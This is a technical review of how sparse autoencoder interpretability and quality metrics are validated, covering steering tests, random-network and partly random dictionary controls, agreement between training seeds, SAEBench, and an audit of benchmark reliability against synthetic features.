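If describable latents are directions that the network uses, then adding one to the activations, which is called steering, should push the output towards the concept in its description. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with higher interpretability scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six L0 levels. They took the interpretability score from SAEBench and steered with 100 latents from each SAE. A language model then rated whether the output expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

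The SAEs' rankings by interpretability score and by steering performance had a Kendall correlation of 0.30. Leaving ties aside, the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and there was no clear correlation when L0 was 160 or higher. Within groups of SAEs with similar L0, the correlation averaged 0.17, with a margin of error that included zero. Some of the overall correlation may therefore arise because sparser SAEs do better on both measures.

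Wang and colleagues then kept only the latents that most changed the network's confidence in its next token. This at least doubled the average steering score on each of the three models. The improvement had almost no correlation with interpretability (−0.07), which they took as a sign that interpretability doesn't matter for the best steering latents. That conclusion is too strong, because they measured improvement as a percentage, and an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain. Comparing interpretability with the steering scores of the selected latents would test the claim more directly.

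The weak association is still a problem for the inference from "describable" to "used by the network", since it was reasonable to predict a strong one. But steering is an imperfect test of use. The network might use a direction only in combination with others, or only in certain contexts, so adding it to an unrelated text could just make the writing worse. A direction can also steer the output even if the network doesn't normally use it.

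### Features without a short description

A low score is as ambiguous as a high one, because the superposition hypothesis doesn't imply that people can put every feature into words. OpenAI noted that a neuron might represent a concept that people don't understand or have no word for, and the same could be true of a feature. Smith's example of a direction that works like a counter is such a case.

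Other features may have a simple description that the usual pipeline can't find, because it uses only the text that comes before the network's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the network produce words connected with reputation. It fires on texts with no simple pattern, and its detection score was 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On average, the effects on the output were slightly easier to describe for latents with low fuzzing scores than for those with high scores. Leaving out these effects may also be why Cunningham and colleagues' latents lost their advantage in the last layer, where a latent's main role may be to predict the next token.

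The pipeline can also miss a pattern for practical reasons. Paulo and colleagues gave the describing model 32-token passages, so they expected it to miss features that depend on longer context. Tian and colleagues inspected latents with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores. Most looked interpretable, and the low scores seemed to be noise.

How much a score should change our belief that a latent is a true feature depends on what share of true features have short descriptions, which nobody knows for a language model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of true features would get a high score, as would 40% of latents that don't match any true feature. Starting from even odds, a high score raises the probability that a latent is a true feature to 60%, and a low score reduces it to 40%. If only 40% of true features would get a high score, the score wouldn't change the probability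 at all, and if even fewer would, a high score would lower it.

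## Scores obtained from random networks and random dictionaries

Researchers cannot remove the features from a language model and measure the score again, so they replace part of the setup with random numbers and check how far the score drops.

One control trains an ordinary SAE on a network with random weights to test whether a score reflects something the network learned. Since this network has learned nothing, a high score must come from the text, the architecture or the SAE. The other control keeps the trained network but sets part of the SAE to random values, which training can't change or can change only slightly. It tests whether the SAE must learn the right directions, or when its latents should fire, to score well.

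### Ordinary dictionaries on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Most were TopK SAEs with 64 latents per dimension, 32 of them active on each token. For every model, they compared the trained network with four alternatives:

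- a network whose weights are all Gaussian noise, with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
- the same kind of network, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the trained output matrix
- the Pythia network as it was before training began
- a noise control, which is the trained network with a new random vector as the embedding for every occurrence of a token, so that "cat" looks different each time

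A language model described 100 latents from each SAE and then did the fuzzing test. In many settings, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the two overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. Explained variance followed much the same pattern. The team also trained SAEs on ten times as much text for two of the models and got qualitatively similar results.

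The noise control provides limited evidence about interpretability. Its activations carry no information about which words are in the text, so no description of the text could predict them. The near-chance result shows only that the test doesn't give high scores to arbitrary descriptions.

The interpretability score was also insensitive to large differences between dictionaries. On the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with only two latents per dimension and four latents active at a time. These SAEs scored clearly worse than the standard ones on explained variance and loss recovered, but about the same on interpretability.

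The kind of latent did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how a latent's activation was spread over different tokens in its strongest examples. The entropy is zero if the latent fires only on the word "papers", and it rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks, but in random networks it was generally lower and did not rise this way, so their latents remained tied to one or a few tokens.

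In a random sample of latents from the largest model, one latent from the untrained network fires on "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaches, simulators or running shoes. One from the trained network fires on "Development" and "Authority" in names like "Economic Development Authority". A latent that fires on the word "trainers" is easy to describe, so it can score well even though the network has not processed the word's meaning.

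Latents in the noise control also had high entropy because they fired on many tokens for no describable reason, so high entropy alone isn't evidence of abstract features. In random networks, latents that fired on more varied tokens tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained network had latents with accurate descriptions that fired on varied tokens. The share of such latents would be a better measure than the average score, which also includes latents that fire on a single token.

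### The one-layer network

Anthropic had already tried a random-network control in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The team shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in its one-layer transformer, which keeps the distribution of the weights but destroys their arrangement, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the team couldn't make much sense of them. Anthropic concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

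Heap and colleagues cite this as a case where interpretability scores did separate trained from random networks, and they suggest that model size explains the difference. They report that in their own experiments, random networks scored relatively low when the model was small, and the gap narrowed in larger models. Their evidence is mixed, because elsewhere in the paper they describe the results for trained and random networks as similar even in the smallest model.

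The two studies may disagree less than they appear to. Both found that random networks produce single-token latents. Anthropic inspected the latents of its random network and based its conclusion on those not tied to a single token. An average score counts every well-described single-token latent as a success. If Anthropic had averaged fuzzing scores over all the latents, its random network might have scored well too.

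Results from other kinds of data suggest that the gap between trained and random networks depends on how much meaning the input already makes explicit. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones. They point out that a rare concept in language, such as "serendipitous", often has its own rare word, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare, and no single piece or square stands for it. A random network can preserve the identity of a word, but the chess input contains no equivalent symbol for a fork.

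In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) ran the same control on medical scans. They trained 32 SAEs on each of three networks: BiomedParse, a model for medical images; DINOv3, a general image model; and an untrained copy of BiomedParse. Explained variance did not separate the untrained network from the trained ones. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.92 for the untrained network and 0.65 to 0.84 for DINOv3.

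Classifying anatomy from the latents did separate the trained networks from the untrained one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the untrained network's SAEs scored 0.61 to 0.65, while the best SAEs for the trained networks scored above 0.8. But Wesp and colleagues don't report how well a classifier does on the untrained network's full activations. Those activations may contain less readable information about anatomy, in which case the low score reflects the network and is little evidence about the SAE.

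They also scored each latent by how consistently the same organs appeared in the images that activated it most. They describe the untrained network as scoring well below both trained ones, but its range of 0.04 to 0.20 is almost entirely within BiomedParse's range of 0.04 to 0.39. Only DINOv3, at 0.36 to 0.71, scored clearly above the untrained network.

A test based on the network's output should be harder for a random network to pass. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a language model described each latent from the texts that activate it, then used the description to predict which next tokens the latent makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing gives 50%. In a network with random weights, a latent's effect on the output has no learned connection to the texts that activate it, so the score should be about 50%. The 74% is therefore better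 evidence of something learned than a similar score for predicting activations would be.

### Superposition in a network that has learned nothing

A random network can have superposition, so the features that SAEs find in random networks may be real, and finding them there does not make the SAEs' findings in trained networks meaningless. A language model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and each has its own vector in a space of perhaps a few thousand dimensions or fewer. Exactly one token is present at each position. Even with random embeddings, the input is therefore a set of directions that outnumber the dimensions, with one active at a time.

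Multiplying by a random matrix preserves this structure. Heap and colleagues write the input as

x = Dz + ε

where z holds the strengths of the sparse features, the columns of D are their directions, and ε is a little noise. After multiplication by a matrix W, this becomes

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The strengths z stay the same, and only the directions change. For example, if W doubles the horizontal coordinate, three unit directions 120 degrees apart become (2, 0), (−1, √3/2) and (−1, −√3/2). There are still three features in two dimensions, each active as often as before.

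Real networks also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested how such steps affect synthetic data with 512 features in 256 dimensions. They passed the data through two random layers with a ReLU between them and trained SAEs on both the inputs and the outputs. For comparison, they repeated this with Gaussian data that had the same mean and standard deviation but no sparse features. They used explained variance at a given sparsity as a proxy for superposition.

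The SAEs did much better on the superposed inputs than on the Gaussian inputs, as the proxy requires. This advantage almost disappeared after the data passed through the random layers. The team suggests that random layers produce fairly sparse-looking outputs whatever the input is. When the team repeated the test with word vectors, the random layers also improved the SAEs' results on both the word vectors and the matching Gaussian data.

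The high scores on random Pythia networks thus have two possible explanations, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more. If the networks mainly preserve superposition that is already in the text, the SAEs have found something real, but the network has not learned to use it. If random layers create the appearance of sparsity, a good trade-off between sparsity and error can arise without any sparse features in the input, so the trade-off is a poor test of the hypothesis. On either explanation, we can't use a random network's score as the score we would expect if superposition were false. It is a better guide to the score we would expect if the network had learned nothing.

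### Partly random dictionaries on trained networks

Korznikov and colleagues applied the other control in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the paper that also tested recovery on synthetic data. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with 32 latents per dimension, and compared each with three partly random versions:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder, which determines when each latent fires.
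- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions, and training may turn them as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- The frozen encoder responds to random directions in the activation. Training adjusts the firing thresholds and the decoder's directions.

The table gives results for JumpReLU SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with an average of 160 active latents. The sparse probing scores use either one latent or five. The editing score comes from RAVEL, where a successful edit might change Paris's country to Japan but leave its language as French.

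| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The frozen decoder's explained variance depends on the distribution of its random directions. It was 0.58 when the directions had the same covariance as real activations, and so pointed more often in directions along which the activations vary. It was 0.46 when every direction was equally likely.

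Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs and that current metrics can't be used to establish that features are meaningful. The claim of a match fits the soft-frozen decoder best. The other two baselines explained clearly less variance than the trained SAE, and the gap was wider on Llama, where trained SAEs explained about 80% of the variance, soft-frozen ones about 70%, and those with a fully frozen decoder at most 43%.

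The choice of baseline matters even more for interpretability. An interpretability score depends on when a latent fires, and the encoder determines that. If only the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn, so latents can fire on meaningful properties even though they write random directions. Only freezing the encoder makes the firing patterns random. Among BatchTopK SAEs, the average interpretability score was 0.90 with full training and 0.88 with soft freezing, but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7. The score can therefore distinguish learned firing patterns from random ones, even if it can't establish that a latent matches a true feature.

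Probing accuracy also depends on when latents fire, but here the frozen encoder came closer to the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The gap is wider with five latents than with one. Guessing gives 0.5, so in the table the trained SAE beats guessing by 0.34 and the frozen encoder by 0.25. The team calls the frozen encoder's five-latent results only marginally weaker, which understates this difference.

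The editing score averages the success of the intended change with the preservation of everything else, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones. The baselines match the trained SAEs at these layers because none of the SAEs edits much better than doing nothing. The results are more informative at layer 12 of Gemma, where the soft-frozen decoder did as well as the trained SAE and the frozen decoder scored only slightly above 0.5.

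The team also tested the differences statistically, using three seeds for each SAE. The trained SAEs did significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on one-latent probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With only three seeds, a difference that isn't significant is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

### How random a soft-frozen direction is

The strongest result in the paper comes from the soft-frozen decoder, so its meaning depends on how much such a decoder can learn. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees. At that limit, a direction has the form

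d = 0.8s + 0.6v

where s is the random starting direction and v is any direction perpendicular to it. Training is free to choose v, so it can determine 36% of the direction's squared length. If v is a true feature, the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. By comparison, Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and even the nearest of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with a given feature.

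Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any soft-frozen latent can point exactly at an arbitrary feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They infer that the SAE must work by combining nearly fixed random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments". The calculation rules out an exact match, but a 37-degree turn is not a small adjustment, and a cosine similarity of 0.6 is far above chance.

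Several partly turned latents can also represent a feature well together. Suppose n latents all turn towards the same feature and fire together with equal strength, while their random parts are perpendicular to one another. The parts along the feature add up, but the random parts largely cancel. With the best scaling, the share of the feature's squared length that they reconstruct is

0.36n ÷ (0.36n + 0.64)

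One latent reconstructs 36%, five reconstruct 74% and ten reconstruct 85%. A soft-frozen dictionary could therefore learn real features as combinations of latents, without containing any of them as a single direction, but whether the SAEs do this is not known.

The team also tightened the limit, using BatchTopK SAEs at the same layer of Gemma:

| Largest turn allowed | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
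|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 18 degrees | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 26 degrees | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 37 degrees | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Turning the decoder directions 18 degrees from their random starting points closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance between the frozen and fully trained decoders, and most of the gap in editing. These gains come from what the SAE learned, since the starting directions were equally random in every row, so the results don't support the view that random directions are nearly as good as trained ones. They support the narrower conclusion that a dictionary can score well on explained variance, interpretability and editing even if few or none of its latents closely match a true feature. That is still a serious problem for the usual argument from good scores.

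Ordinary SAEs might not be very different from random dictionaries. After 5% of the training in one JumpReLU run, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, and most of its directions were still close to where they had started. By the end, it explained 86%. Korznikov and colleagues think this suggests that SAEs reduce their error mostly without finding new directions. If that were true of finished SAEs, dictionaries with different random starting points would end up with different directions.

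### Agreement between training seeds

We can check whether an SAE has found the true features by training it twice on the same activations, with different random seeds, and comparing the latents. Two dictionaries that have found the true features should agree, so the test doesn't need a list of those features. If two soft-frozen latents with unrelated starting points turned as far as they could towards the same feature, each would have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature, and their similarity to each other would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

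Paulo and Belrose (2025) made this comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and found that the dictionaries can differ substantially. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) follows their method. It computes the cosine similarity between every latent in one dictionary and every latent in the other, and reports the share of latents with a counterpart above 0.7. A stricter count pairs the latents one to one and includes a pair only if the encoder and the decoder both give that pairing, each with a similarity above 0.7.

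How often latents match by chance at a threshold of 0.7 depends on the number of latents and dimensions. In the earlier example of points spread evenly around a circle, if two SAEs each learn four evenly spaced latents, every latent is within 45 degrees of one in the other set, however the two sets are rotated. The cosine similarity between them is then at least 0.71, so every latent has a match above the threshold even though there are no features to find. In thousands of dimensions, random directions are very unlikely to reach the same threshold.

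*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares each agreement score with the score for random dictionaries. When compute was limited, the reconstruction error could appear to have settled while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. Longer training raised the agreement between directions, but agreement in when the latents fire and how they affect the network lagged behind. A researcher who stops training when the error levels off may have a dictionary whose directions match those from another run hardly better than chance.

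If agreement is still rising when training stops, disagreement is also weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because some of it comes from too little training rather than from the absence of definite features. But the same finding weakens any positive conclusion drawn from the dictionary's reconstruction error.

Disagreement between runs may also come from dictionaries that are too small. Suppose a network has 200,000 equally important features and each SAE has room for 100,000. If each run learns a random selection of the features, only half of one dictionary's latents will have a counterpart in another run's dictionary, even though every latent is a true feature. The number of distinct latents found across many runs should then level off near 200,000, whereas new ones should keep appearing if the latents are arbitrary.

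*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares latents that reappear across seeds (stable) with those that don't (unstable). The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the network's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms, such as particular strings of characters. Together, however, the unstable latents spanned subspaces of relatively few dimensions that did reappear across seeds.

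A dictionary that is too small could explain why rare patterns differ between runs, but it wouldn't by itself lead us to expect the unstable latents to share a small subspace. That subspace might hold structure with no preferred directions, like the circle, which each SAE divides up differently. If so, counting those latents as features would overstate the number of features. The stable latents are better candidates for true features, so counting only those would be a more cautious way to argue that features outnumber dimensions.

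Some of the disagreement seems to come from how SAEs are trained. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder with a search for the best sparse combination of latents on each input, and uses that combination in every dictionary update. This improved agreement between seeds for vision and language models, at various dictionary widths and sparsity levels. The paper hypothesizes that an ordinary encoder often picks poor combinations, and that updating the dictionary with them pushes different runs towards different directions. If so, disagreement between ordinary SAEs is partly a failure of training, and is weaker evidence about whether the network has a definite set of features.

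Agreement between training runs doesn't prove that a latent is a true feature. Every run may make the same mistake if it always reduces the training loss, as when a "snake" latent absorbs "starts with S". SAEs trained on a random network might also agree, since the same words recur in every run. Principal component analysis finds the same directions each time without assuming that sparse features exist.

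Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, replicated *Towards Monosemanticity* on another one-layer model and reported in a comment published with the paper that more than half of the latents fired extremely rarely. Almost all of these had nearly the same encoder direction, which reappeared with other seeds. Nanda took this as a sign that the direction was a property of the model and not just an artefact of the SAE, but he couldn't interpret it. When he forced an SAE to avoid the direction, another cluster of rare latents formed around a new one. Anthropic had seen a similar cluster in its own dictionaries and thought that the training process had probably produced it.

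## How far the measures agree, and which track known features

If every measure tracked how well an SAE recovered the network's true features, all the measures would rank a set of SAEs in roughly the same order. Researchers can check for this agreement on a language model without knowing its features, by scoring many SAEs with many measures. They can also train SAEs on synthetic data with known features and check whether the scores track how well each SAE recovered them.

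### Two hundred dictionaries and eight scores

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs cover seven designs, three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

Each SAE gets eight scores, including loss recovered, automated interpretability, absorption, the RAVEL editing test and sparse probing. Sparse probing uses texts that people have labelled with concepts such as a profession, language or topic. It averages each latent's activation over each text, picks the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without a given concept, and fits a simple classifier to those latents alone. High accuracy at k = 1 means that a single latent detects the concept well.

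The other three measures change or remove latents and look at the consequences:

- Unlearning suppresses latents that fire on texts about dangerous biology. It measures how far the network's accuracy on biology questions falls while its accuracy on unrelated questions stays above 99%.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. It then removes the N latents most closely tied to gender. Suppose the classifier's accuracy on balanced data rises from 65% to 80%, and a classifier trained without the bias reaches 95%. Removal has closed half of the gap, so the score is 0.5.
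- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the N latents most important for one class, such as dentists. If the classifier for dentists loses 20 percentage points and those for other professions lose 2 on average, the score is 0.18.

With 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight measures (sparse probing, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP). They led the other designs by 30 to 40% on SCR and absorption. But at an L0 below 100, they came fifth of seven on loss recovered, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. Someone choosing a design by the usual sparsity-fidelity curve would have rejected the design that scored best on most of the other measures.

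The five wins are probably not independent, because Matryoshka training favours general latents and the labelled concepts are mostly general ones, such as a profession or the first letter of a word. The Matryoshka lead often disappeared at an L0 above 200, and it was absent on SCR for Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this smaller model represents concepts like professions less robustly. ReLU SAEs, the worst design on loss recovered, had the best scores of all on one-latent probing once their L0 exceeded 200.

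Whether a wider dictionary is better also depends on the measure. Going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every design. But absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and so did SCR for most. The choice of measure therefore matters for any argument that uses the number of latents in a wide dictionary as a count of features. Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine the scores into one number because the weights would be arbitrary.

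### Scoring the same dictionary again

Some of this disagreement could be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench and *SynthSAEBench*, audited six of the measures. The six include a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but not absorption or unlearning.

Chanin began by scoring one public SAE for Gemma 2 2B five times, changing only the random seed of the test. With a standard deviation of s between runs, two SAEs scored once each have to differ by about

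2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before the difference is significant at the 95% level. The √2 is there because both scores vary, and the 2.78 allows for estimating s from only five runs.

| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
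| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.04 |

At this setting, the smallest reliable difference in TPP is larger than the TPP score. Three other SAEs, including one for GPT-2 and one for Llama, showed a similar pattern.

Averaging several runs makes it possible to trust smaller differences. With three runs of each SAE, the same formula gives a threshold of about 2.3s, although the paper states 1.6s. For one-latent probing on five datasets, the threshold is 0.02. Shi and colleagues quote one-latent probing scores of 0.72 for trained SAEs and 0.69 for partly random ones. That gap of 0.03 is too small to trust from one run of each but large enough from three.

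### Scores over the course of training

A measure of quality should generally improve as an SAE trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction error, both versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability and the overall RAVEL score all improved.

TPP improved in all four SAEs when the test removed 10 latents, and got worse in all four when it removed 50 or more. SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs even at its standard setting of 10 latents, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Over the whole run, these declines exceed the smallest reliable difference in the table.

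Chanin treats these declines as a clear sign that the measures are faulty, since they imply that training makes an SAE worse. That is the most likely explanation, but the declines alone don't prove it. Training can encourage absorption, so an SAE might get worse in some ways while its error falls. Distinguishing a faulty measure from a worsening SAE requires knowing the true features.

### Rankings of very different and very similar dictionaries

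To compare rankings, Chanin used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For four SAEs it is

ρ = 1 − Σd² ÷ 10

where d is the difference between an SAE's ranks on the two measures. If the measures agree except that two neighbours have swapped places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8.

Among the two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, the average correlation between pairs of measures was 0.44. It was 0.08 in the other set, four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested sizes training drew at each step, from one to four. One-latent and ten-latent probing, two settings of the same test, had a correlation of −0.4.

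Both averages come from only four SAEs, so they are rough. The 0.44 may also overstate how far the measures agree, because it includes near-duplicates such as mean squared error and explained variance, which rank SAEs the same way whenever they use the same activations. The 0.08 could be low even if the measures are valid, because valid measures will rank SAEs more or less at random when all four are almost equally good.

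Chanin trained each of the four similar variants with three seeds to find out how much of this was noise. The analysis divides each score's variation into differences between variants, between seeds, and between checkpoints of the same run. If a score were pure noise, the variants' share would exceed 20% less than once in a thousand trials. Only 7 of the 34 scores exceeded 20%: four basic statistics of the reconstruction and the latents in use, the 113-dataset probing score with one and with five latents, and the overall RAVEL score. The variants' share was 16% for both automated interpretability and the spliced-in loss.

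Noise is therefore a large part of the 0.08, but some of it may reflect real disagreement. The variant with one nested size had the best reconstruction error in all three seeds, while the variant with two sizes scored best on probing with five latents in all three. If winners were random, a given score would have the same winner in all three seeds only one time in 16, but with 34 scores, a few such repeats are expected.

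### Checking the scores against known features

A steady measure that agrees with the others could still be measuring the wrong thing. Chanin therefore used the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of these features form 128 trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does, and siblings never fire together. Some features fire much more often than others.

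Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the data, using five designs at seven values of L0. Each SAE has 4,096 latents, too few for all the features. The audit assumes that the SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features and uses the rarer ones as a control. A good measure shouldn't track recovery of the rarer features, because the dictionary has no room for them.

Recovery here means the average cosine similarity between latents and true features after matching each latent to a different feature. This is stricter than taking each feature's nearest latent, because the matching is one-to-one. The table gives the rank correlation between recovery and each score across the 35 SAEs. The tests use the frequent features, and brackets show how many latents each test uses or removes.

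| Measure | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 (1) | 0.76 (4) | 0.49 (16) |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 (1) | 0.68 (4) | 0.87 (16) |
| TPP | −0.03 (10) | 0.46 (100) | 0.60 (500) |
| SCR | 0.65 (10) | −0.15 (100) | −0.64 (500) |

Sparse probing tracks recovery fairly well. Probing for rare features served as a control, and its correlations with recovery were close to zero or negative. The control worked less well on synthetic data in which features fired more often, where probing for features outside the dictionary also tracked recovery.

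An example from Chanin explains the rise from 0.48 to 0.87 for combinations of features. A network might store the concept "is the letter L" as two features, one for the capital and one for the small letter. A perfect dictionary has a latent for each, so if the two are equally common, a classifier limited to one latent (k = 1) misses half the Ls and scores 75% on a balanced test. A worse dictionary that merged the two features could score 100%. A low score at k = 1 can therefore mean that the dictionary is more finely divided than the label.

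TPP fails in different ways depending on how many latents are removed. With 10 removed, the score improves during training but is unrelated to recovery. With 500 removed, it correlates with recovery at 0.60 but gets worse during training. That correlation rises to 0.71 when the test uses features that the dictionary has no room for. Karvonen and colleagues also found higher TPP scores for SAEs trained on a random network than for those trained on the real one, though they warn that the two are hard to compare because classifiers on the random network start from a lower accuracy.

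At its standard setting, SCR underrates a perfect dictionary, though it otherwise looks about as good as sparse probing. Chanin built one from the 4,096 most frequent features, with latents that always have exactly the right activations. It scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, whose recovery was between 0.56 and 0.79. One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary holds the unwanted feature in a single latent, so removing nine more can only delete information the classifier needs. That would also explain why the correlation turns negative when the test removes hundreds of latents.

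Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP. Two of Matryoshka's five wins on SAEBench are therefore much weaker evidence, and the audit didn't cover a third, absorption. Tests on known features are also inconclusive. *SynthSAEBench* reported the best quality scores for Matryoshka SAEs, but in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* they recovered almost none of the equally frequent features, while TopK recovered nearly all. These results are hard to compare because the features in the second paper were independent, without the hierarchy and correlations of *SynthSAEBench*, and the two papers define recovery differently.

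This test couldn't cover automated interpretability, because synthetic features have no meaning that anyone could put into words. It couldn't cover RAVEL either, because RAVEL needs a language model whose answers can change. The evidence for these two measures is that they are steady and improve with training, which doesn't establish that they track true features.

### What sparse probing can miss

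The correlation between sparse probing and recovery is surprising, because recovery depends on the decoder's directions and probing never uses the decoder. To test how the metrics respond to wrong decoder directions, Chanin shuffled the decoder of a public SAE for Gemma, so that every latent fired as before but wrote some other latent's direction. Sparse probing scored 0.857, compared with 0.858 for the intact SAE, and automated interpretability stayed at 0.790, but RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

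Probing and automated interpretability can therefore serve as proxies for the quality of the directions only when training has fitted the encoder and decoder to each other, as it had for the 35 SAEs.

Sparse probing can also give near-perfect scores to SAEs whose directions are well off the true ones. In the synthetic test, accuracy with 16 latents and single features was above 99% for almost every SAE, although recovery never exceeded 0.79. The score does not penalise a latent for firing too often, because the classifier can set its own threshold. Its correlation with how accurately latents fire was mostly lower, and was −0.22 for single features with 16 latents.

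### Steady without being valid

Reconstruction error separates SAEs more cleanly than any other measure in the audit. Chanin divided the spread in scores between the four very different SAEs by how much each SAE's score fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. This ratio was 14.2 for mean squared error, 8.4 for the spliced-in loss, between 5 and 7 for the larger version of sparse probing, and 1.8 for automated interpretability.

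The error is this steady because it is an average over every entry of a great many activations, and computing it involves no sampled latents, no language model as judge and no classifier to train. Training also minimises this error, so it tends to fall smoothly.

None of these reasons has to do with features. On the points spread around a circle, the error falls every time the number of latents doubles, and no amount of repetition would show that the data contain no features. On synthetic data with features, three of the four designs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recovered only 7 to 9% of them while explaining about 71% of the variance. Shi and colleagues describe a mechanism for another such case in *SynthSAEBench*. SAEs that choose latents by matching pursuit lower their error by using the overlap between true directions, without learning those directions.

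Researchers can correct for a noisy measure by repeating the test, but repetition doesn't help when a measure consistently tracks the wrong quantity, because such a measure gives the same wrong ranking every time.

### What the synthetic check takes for granted

The synthetic activations are sums of sparse features along fixed directions, with about 21 features per dimension, so additivity, sparsity and excess are true by construction. The audit can therefore show that if activations have this form, SAEs with better probing scores tend to have better directions. It can't show that a language model's activations have this form, so the measure's success on synthetic data doesn't make a good probing score on Gemma evidence for superposition.

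Like the earlier recovery experiments, the audit doesn't include a control without superposition, such as data with no more features than dimensions. The rare features can't serve as that control because they are also in superposition.

Failure on the synthetic data is easier to interpret than success. According to Shi and colleagues, *SynthSAEBench* presents its benchmark as a minimum that a method should meet, because real activations may be less orderly. SCR's failure on data this favourable is therefore a strong reason to distrust it on a language model.

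Board games offer a check that doesn't assume superposition. A network trained to predict moves in chess or Othello has to track the board, and the true board state is known however the network stores it. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study, also led by Karvonen, that tried to rebuild chess boards from SAE latents. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best SAEs scored 0.85, and SAEs trained on a random network scored 0.01. Linear classifiers on the full activations scored 0.98, so the SAEs had lost some of the information about the board.

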